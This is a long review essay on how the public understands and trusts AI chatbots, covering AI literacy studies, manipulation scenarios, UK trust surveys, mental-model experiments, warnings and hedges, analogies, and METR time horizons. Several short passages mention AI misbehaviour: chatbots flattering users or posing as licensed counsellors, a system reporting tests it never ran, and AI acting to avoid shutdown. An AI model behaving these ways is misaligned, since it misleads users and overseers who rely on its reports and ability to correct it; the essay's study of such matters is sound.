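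*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, finds little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes users more likely to change their beliefs in response to a chatbot. The one study it cites linked such changes more strongly to seeing the chatbot as intelligent than to seeing it as conscious.

### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in most of its studies that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. The studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, not people's own estimates. Most people expect those who understand AI to be keenest on using it. When researchers asked 36 senior managers at a European insurance company, all 36 said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

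"Receptivity" covered several things, but not whether people followed a machine's advice. The last column shows how much average receptivity differed for people with five more correct answers on the knowledge test. The first and third groups took a 25-question test and the others a 17-question test, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| People | What the researchers measured | Change with five more correct answers |
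|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to have AI help write assignments, from 1 to 5 | -0.25 |
| 401 online participants | Their own report of how often they had used AI tools, from 1 to 5 | -0.5 |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks, from 1 to 7 | -0.5 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement that AI products are useful and trustworthy, from 1 to 7 | -0.2 |

Tully and colleagues explain the pattern by a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem without having loved anyone may be astonished that it does. People with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and they reported more awe. In the statistical analysis, seeing AI as magical and feeling awe accounted for part of the link between knowledge and receptivity.

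The same people rated AI as less capable and less ethical than people with higher scores did, and they were more afraid of its effect on humanity. They wanted to use AI despite trusting it less in several respects, which is a good reason not to treat enthusiasm for AI as trust in it.

If people who know less about AI prefer it more because it seems magical, that pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need a human. In their last study, Tully and colleagues randomly gave 1,006 people one of two lists of tasks. One list included writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet, and the other included checking an editorial's facts and sources. People with five more correct answers about AI had a preference for AI that was 0.6 points lower on the first list and 0.4 points higher on the second. People who knew more about AI were therefore not hostile to it in general, since they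 were more favorable to it for tasks that looked like computing.

Random assignment shows that the kind of task changes the link between knowledge and preference, but not that knowledge causes the preference, because nobody taught participants anything about AI. The evidence for magic is also correlational. Careless answers could explain some of the pattern too. People who click through a survey without reading will score badly on a knowledge test and land near the middle of every scale, so they will look keener on AI than careful people where careful people's answers are low, and less keen where those answers are high. The researchers used attention checks, and in the student study, where 42% failed one, the result was the same with or without those who failed.

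In a comparison of 27 countries, those with more AI expertise were less enthusiastic about AI, but they also tend to be richer. Adjusting for differences in income, schooling and life expectancy shrank the link between expertise and enthusiasm by about 40% but did not eliminate it.

If ignorance does make AI more attractive, companies have a reason to keep it mysterious. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) says that advertising AI's "magic" may encourage people to adopt it but also lead them to overestimate it. People would then use AI more without getting better at judging when to trust it.

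### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For decades psychologists found that people preferred a human's judgment to an algorithm's, even where the algorithm did better, a tendency they call algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Other researchers have found a preference for the machine (algorithm appreciation) and a habit of accepting an automated system's suggestions without enough checking (automation bias).

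Tully and colleagues argue that seeing AI as magical helps to reconcile these findings. An algorithm that does something people thought only humans could do may attract those who know little about AI and put off those who know more. The findings also differ partly because the experiments used different tasks. In a study of 1,099 people and 26 tasks, from data analysis to recommending a romantic partner, people were more willing to let algorithms do the tasks that seemed objective. An experiment on sales forecasts may therefore find that people prefer algorithms, and one on dating may find that they avoid them, even if the participants hold the same general view of machines.

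Trust also depends on whether people see the machine fail. In the population quiz, more than a third of the advice was wrong, but participants did not find out which. They accepted as much advice in the second half of the quiz as in the first, and people who got worse advice were about as willing to take it as those who got better advice. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, studied people who had seen the errors. Most chatbot users are more like the quiz participants, since they seldom learn that an answer was wrong.

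### When an answer makes no sense

When an error is obvious, people's ideas about the machine affect how they interpret it. For *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced nonsense, then interviewed them. Experienced users called the nonsense an error, while novices thought the model had chosen to produce it.

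Participants found ChatGPT polite and soothing before the nonsense. Afterwards, it suddenly seemed either an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to people. Someone who thinks a program has intentions, and not just a fault that a restart might fix, has to wonder what those intentions are. Rapp and colleagues recorded interpretations and feelings but did not measure reliance. They also could not assign people to be novices, so something else about the novices may explain the difference.

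Hallucinations are also rarely nonsense. Most false statements from a chatbot look like true ones, and a reader who doesn't notice the mistake won't diagnose it or feel uneasy. A novice may therefore be alarmed by harmless gibberish but believe an invented court case is real.

How a chatbot responds to a complaint may affect what people do after a failure. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages that 36 students exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted that a student would use it more the following week better than any kind of completed task did. Students used it less after they had to keep rewording requests or when it declined a task without trying.

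The researchers suggest that people find it rewarding when a failed exchange is put right, because they apply social rules to computers. But ChatGPT usually apologises after a user has pointed out a mistake, and students who bother to do that may already be the most committed to using it. The logs are better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire because they record behaviour, but they can't distinguish between these explanations. An apology also doesn't make the next answer more likely to be right, so relying on a chatbot more because it apologised is not calibrated trust.

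### Whom people blame

A chatbot can also mislead people in ways that look deliberate, whereas nonsense looks like a malfunction. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people in the United States and China 11 short scenarios, each with two replies to the same request. One reply was neutral and the other used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, unrequested product recommendations or a claim to be a licensed counsellor. Participants said whether either reply seemed manipulative, which they preferred and, if they saw manipulation, who they thought was responsible.

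Whom people blamed depended on the tactic. When a chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When it produced a list of academic references, some of them apparently made up, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People probably saw the false professional licence as part of the product's design and the false references as a known fault of language models. In the flattery scenario, six people blamed the user for believing the flattery.

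People can blame a model without believing that it has intentions. One participant thought that "the model itself might have bias", and another attributed its behaviour to its nature. Both could be describing a mechanical fault, much as a driver blames the brakes. The novices in Rapp and colleagues' interviews came closer to seeing the system as an agent. A survey with only the question "who is responsible?" would not distinguish the two groups.

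In 18% of the cases where participants recognised a reply as manipulative, they still preferred it, some because it was comforting or convenient. One woman doubted a chatbot's flattering estimate of her IQ but liked having a definite number. Some participants who knew little about AI doubted themselves instead of the machine, though self-rated knowledge had no consistent link with how many tactics people spotted. The participants were a small group, many in their early twenties, judging written scenarios, and people might be less alert in their own conversations.

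### Trust and use in the United Kingdom

Large surveys can show how common trust is, but not whether it is deserved. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026). Each person rated how much they trusted six sources of information on two of six topics. The table shows how many trusted information from a language model to be accurate.

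| Topic | At least somewhat | Very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

Most of this trust is mild. People generally trusted language models less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media. They trusted the models far less on relationships than on any other topic, which suggests that people distinguish between topics. But a survey cannot show whether 71% is too much or too little without also testing how often the answers on public services are right.

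People who used a language model at least weekly had odds of trusting it that were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people, depending on the topic. For example, if half of the other people trusted it, giving odds of one to one, odds four times as high would mean that 80% of weekly users did. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust a chatbot may use it more. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

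Use and trust did not always go together. Among regular users, each extra decade of age lowered the odds of using a language model for every activity surveyed. But when the researchers adjusted for regular use, older people had slightly higher odds of trusting a model about elections, legal matters and health. Graduates were more likely than others to use a model for practical tasks, but not clearly more likely to use it for emotional support or deep conversation. We would expect something similar from Tully and colleagues' results, although a degree is a poor measure of AI knowledge.

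Enock and Margetts did not ask people how they think language models work, so their survey can't link these levels of trust to any particular belief. They did ask regular users how human their exchanges felt, and about 45% said slightly, 36% moderately and 5% completely. They did not test whether these people trusted the models more.

The participants had volunteered through an online research platform, and 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey by Ipsos for the BBC. The figures therefore represent people who are comfortable online better than they represent the country. They also don't measure how much people rely on a source. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source they trust enough, rather than one they trust more, because it is quicker to reach. For example, someone who trusts doctors most may still ask a chatbot a question at midnight and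 act on the answer.

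## How can AI's abilities be explained to the public?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to judge the answer using whatever idea of chatbots they already have. A better explanation of chatbots might help them, but people use many complicated machines well without knowing how they work. Kieras and Bovair (1983) pointed out in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* that almost anyone can make an overseas phone call, though very few people know how the telephone system works. Their experiments, also published as a journal article in 1984, tested when knowing how a device works helps people use it.

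### The starship control panel

Forty people learned to make a light flash on a small panel with an on/off switch, a knob, two buttons and four lights. Before the training, half of them studied an explanation based on *Star Trek* and had to pass a quiz on it. The explanation said that the panel fired the weapons of the starship *Enterprise*, that power flowed through an energy booster into two stores, and that the knob selected which store fed the weapons. The other half got no explanation. Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for normal use and eight for handling faults.

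| | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct when tested straight away | 82% | 70% |
| Correct a week later | 79% | 71% |
| Took a shortcut when there was one, a week later | 48% | 16% |

The shortcuts are the most informative result. Kieras and Bovair included useless steps in some procedures. For example, if the booster's light stayed off when the power came on, nothing could fire, so it was pointless to turn the knob and press a button before reporting the fault. People who knew what the booster did could work this out for themselves.

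The explanation also had drawbacks. People spent 19 minutes on average learning it, and it saved them less than 13 minutes of practice. People who had it were more likely to decide wrongly that the weapons could not fire, and so never pressed the button. Nearly everybody mishandled one fault, in which the light on the main store was on but the weapons did not fire. This meant that the weapons themselves were broken, but most people in both groups tried the other store anyway.

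In a second experiment, people had to work out the procedures while thinking aloud. Those who had the explanation reasoned from it and took almost the minimum time, while the others mostly tried one control after another. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use that knowledge to infer what to do, and that the knowledge can be quite superficial. In a follow-up report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras found that the overall purpose of the system and the principles behind it were not important. On this account, people gained little from learning that the panel fired weapons, and much more from learning which parts the knob connected.

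Many true statements about AI do not help people decide how to use it. Knowing that a language model has billions of weights, for example, does not help with this. It is more useful to know that a chatbot that has not searched the web is writing from what it learned in training. A person who knows this can infer that the chatbot may lack information about a drug approved last month, and ask it to search.

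### Lessons about AI

Trials of lessons about AI have mostly measured what people say afterwards. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play a language model being trained. The 141 people who took it scored 55.2 on a questionnaire about their AI literacy, against 51.4 for a comparison group of 133. This is a moderate gain, a little over half the typical difference between one person and another. However, participants were rating their own abilities, so some of the gain may reflect greater confidence. One of the items that improved was about choosing a tool to program an AI, which playing a language model is unlikely to teach.

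Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 in the group that took the lesson and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the comparison group. The paper suggests this was because both groups had heard about AI's limitations. If so, learning how training works made little further difference to trust.

Lower trust is an improvement only if people had been trusting too much. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, argues that good lessons make people more discerning. It cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people who had taken a lesson relied on a model when it did well and were more cautious when its output was uncertain or flawed. In the experiments by Chen, Kim and colleagues, the short video about how models work had a similar but narrower effect, helping people notice when a chatbot contradicted itself.

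The review also concludes that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. The claim about novices is hard to reconcile with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less about AI are more eager to use it. A teacher who assumes that beginners need reassurance could therefore lead some of them to trust AI too much.

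### Warnings

A short warning takes far less time than a lesson and can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that language models can sound confident, make mistakes, and may present information selectively because someone has instructed them to persuade. Without the notice, people moved about 8.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The notice cut this shift by about 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about two points.

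People's general trust in AI barely changed, so the notice seems to have made them warier in that conversation but not of AI in general. Telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general notice. Nobody tested whether people also discounted good arguments, and Orchinik and Rand say future work should try to preserve the benefit of accurate AI.

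*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about risks lowered people's trust in language models for health questions by 0.45 standard deviations, but did not make them surer about when to rely on AI. The average person who saw the information trusted the models less than about two-thirds of those who did not. A version specific to health lowered trust further. People who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge did gain confidence in their decisions, while those who scored lower mainly lost trust.

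Little of this evidence shows how long the effects last. Orchinik and Rand measured people's attitudes as soon as the conversation ended, so their result may not apply to someone who saw the warning a month ago or who sees it every day. Kieras and Bovair retested people after a week, and the advantage of the group given the explanation shrank from 12 percentage points to 8. With about 20 people in each group, that change could be due to chance.

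### Saying "I'm not sure"

A notice that appears under every reply cannot tell people which replies to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and its user is willing to check 30:

| How the user chooses 30 answers to check | Wrong answers found |
|---|---|
| At random, after a general warning | 6 |
| The chatbot expresses doubt about 30 answers, 15 of them wrong | 15 |
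| The chatbot expresses doubt about 30 answers chosen at random | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why expressions of doubt are useful only if they accompany answers that are more likely to be wrong. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

The wording of hedges also matters. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues found that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people agree less often with an AI search engine and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers that came with a hedge.

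### Five comparisons

Most people will never take a lesson on AI, and the explanation they remember will be a comparison. The table lists five common comparisons. Its entries are inferred from each comparison and from what chatbots do, not from data on what people predict.

| "It's like a..." | What people can predict correctly | What people may predict wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | With web search switched on, the answer depends on the pages it finds | Every statement has a source; it cannot write anything new |
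| Autocomplete | It may invent a plausible book title; the wording can change from one try to the next | It cannot solve a long problem or correct itself |
| Tool | It suits some jobs better than others, and the user answers for the result | It does the same thing every time, and only the steps the user specified |
| Colleague | Background information and a request for changes will improve the work | Whatever is easy for a person is easy for it; it remembers last week's talk |
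| Role-player | Its manner depends on the part it has been given; its remarks about itself belong to that part | Its calculations are only pretence; its actions have no real effects |

The idea of describing a chatbot as a role-player comes from Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, who set it out with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in a 2023 article, *Role play with large language models*. The article uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has one object in mind and answers every question about it, but a chatbot can say the same sentence without having settled on anything. Its answers fit the earlier ones, and if the player asks it to produce the final reveal again, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

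Calling an AI a "role-player" lets people talk about what its character wants or believes without concluding that the machine has a fixed self behind it, much as Clark and Fischer suggest people do with robots. The drawback is that people think of acting as harmless, a conclusion Shanahan and his co-authors warned against. If a system playing a character who fears being switched off can also send emails or move money, the character's fear could have real consequences.

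Comparing AI to a colleague has become more tempting as models take on longer jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes a test of six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Someone who thought of these models as colleagues would have given them too much work. But they can do a large part of many such jobs, far more than someone who thought of them as autocomplete would have expected.

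No single comparison gives the right prediction every time, just as the water and crowd pictures of electric current each helped with different problems. Gentner describes a teaching method called bridging analogies, which starts from a comparison the learner already accepts and changes it in small steps. For a chatbot, a teacher could start with the belief that so many people hold:

1. A search engine finds pages that other people wrote.
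2. Now imagine an assistant who reads those pages and writes you a summary. The assistant can misread a page.
3. Now imagine that the internet is down, and the assistant writes from memory in the same confident tone.

The steps pass the test that Kieras and Bovair proposed, because people can infer something to do at each one. From step 2, they can infer that they should open the page behind any claim that matters, and from step 3, that they should look up names, dates and references elsewhere. The screen sometimes shows which step applies by listing the pages the chatbot searched, as the lights did on the starship panel. But the explanation still compares the chatbot to a human assistant, so people may expect it to struggle with the same things people do.

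### What "27 hours" means

News about AI often comes as a number, and a number can mislead as easily as a comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. They work with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A reader who meets the phrase for the first time will probably take it to mean this:

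> AI can now work on its own for 27 hours.

In fact the hours are a person's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the method used before the November update, explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI spends on it. METR's researchers work it out as follows:

1. They pay skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks, and record how long those who succeed take.
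2. They have the AI attempt each task six times.
3. They fit a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for each length of task, measured in human time.
4. They read off the length at which the chance is 50%.

When an AI succeeds at a task, it typically finishes several times faster than a person would. A task that takes a person 27 hours might therefore take an AI a few hours.

The 50% matters as much as the hours. METR's curve relates success to the logarithm of human time. In its simplest form, with a steepness chosen here for easy arithmetic, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

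p = 27 / (27 + t)

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 99% |

On these assumptions, the same model has a time horizon of 27 hours for someone who accepts failure half the time, and 16 minutes for someone who accepts one failure in a hundred. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. METR (2026) explained that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

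An AI that succeeds "half the time" might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. According to METR, the truth is in between. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the others. This limits how much retrying helps. If every attempt had an even chance, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. If only the mixed third had even chances, the figure would be about 66%, because retrying doesn't help with the third that always fail.

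A more accurate version of the news would be:

> The best public AI models now succeed about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person about 27 hours. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The AI usually takes much less time than the person would.

This is longer than the headline, but each added phrase prevents a particular mistake. Naming the kind of task matters because METR's researchers found models weaker on other kinds. When models tried to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

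The phrase "clear instructions" matters too. METR compares the people it pays to do its tasks to new hires or freelancers, who do not know the project. Someone who has worked on the project for years might finish a 27-hour task in a fraction of that time. Readers who take the 50% success rate to mean that the AI is no better than a coin toss will underestimate it, because the AI can produce working software and a user who can check the result loses little by letting it try.

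An accurate description of one model does not explain the trend, because equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons are not necessarily equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for the AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

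The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists have used the chart as evidence that machines will soon be able to do most skilled work, others have used it as evidence of coming disaster, and company bosses have changed their strategies because of it. The chart does not measure how many jobs AI will replace or how likely AI is to escape human control. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as warning that people are "reading too much into the graph".

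### Should chatbots seem human?

Explanations of AI have to compete with the experience of using it, which is like chatting with a person. In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025), Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West argue that telling people not to anthropomorphise these systems will become less effective because the systems now imitate human conversation so convincingly. They see benefits in machines that can adapt their communication to each person, but also dangers of large-scale deception and manipulation. They ask whether companies should use these human-like abilities or deliberately make the systems less human, and they want designers, users and regulators to address the question.

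Some experimental evidence supports making chatbots less human. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, people divided work between humans and an AI better when the AI appeared as a "black box" than when it typed like a chatbot.

However, in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hedge that helped people most used the word "I". A designer who removed the first person to avoid suggesting a mind might also remove a useful sign of doubt. Both results could hold if human-like features attract people's attention but do little to show them what is difficult for the machine. Designers would then have reason to judge each feature separately, since a sentence that expresses doubt, unlike a laughing voice, gives the user information about the answer.

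People also disagree about which words to use for machines, and some critics want writers to stop using "thinks", "knows" and "understands". Lin recommends describing a system by the tasks it can do, and not treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. He also cites research that found personifying metaphors even in UNESCO's official guidance on generative AI.

There are good replies to a ban. Babbage found that avoiding such words made for long-winded descriptions, and the plain terms that Inie and colleagues tried sometimes hid what a product was. Human-like wording also hardly changed readers' opinions in the experiment by Hou and colleagues. A more modest rule is to replace a mental word where it would lead someone to do the wrong thing:

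| Sentence | What a reader may wrongly conclude | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "It knows about your furnace." | It will remember everything else too | "The app has saved a note about your furnace." |
| "It thinks the answer is 42." | Probably nothing harmful | None needed |
| "It lied about testing the program." | It wanted to hurt or trick the user | "It reported a test that it had not run." |

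The last row is the hardest case. The alternative includes the fact users need, which is that they should run the test themselves. But suppose a system reports false results mainly when an honest report would lower its score. "It deceives people when it fails" would then predict its behaviour better than any list of separate errors, and banning "deceives" would weaken the warning. Dennett would accept the word for that reason. Someone who worries that readers will imagine a villain could keep the word and specify when the deception happens.

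### Knowledge and regulation

Voters and officials have to decide about AI as well as use it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that scored them on 16 questions about what AI can already do. The respondents with high scores saw both more promise and more danger in advanced AI:

| Share who agreed | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
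|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |

High scorers were also more likely to support strict regulation. By contrast, 46% of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users and 39% of low scorers. Low scorers' first choice for who should decide about advanced AI was technology companies, while high scorers chose international scientific organisations.

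The survey does not show that teaching people about AI makes them want more regulation. It included no teaching, and the high scorers were also older and better educated than average, which could explain some of the difference in support for regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey and appears to have commissioned it, campaigns for more regulation.

The scoring is a bigger problem because it counts "AI can deceive people" and "AI can act to avoid being shut down" as correct answers. Tests of AI systems support both claims, but people who are already alarmed about AI will tend to agree with them whether or not they know about those tests, and will also tend to favour regulation. The scoring also treats it as correct to say that AI cannot have genuine emotions, though experts disagree about this. Some of the link between knowledge and support for regulation may therefore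 come from how the pollsters defined knowledge.

A fairer test would give half of a random sample the "27 hours" headline and the other half the longer version, then ask everyone whether a city should let an AI system process benefit claims without a human check. The longer version might make some people more cautious, because they learn about the failures, and others less cautious, because they learn how hard the tasks are. The answers would show whether the explanation changed people's decisions, which a knowledge score does not measure.
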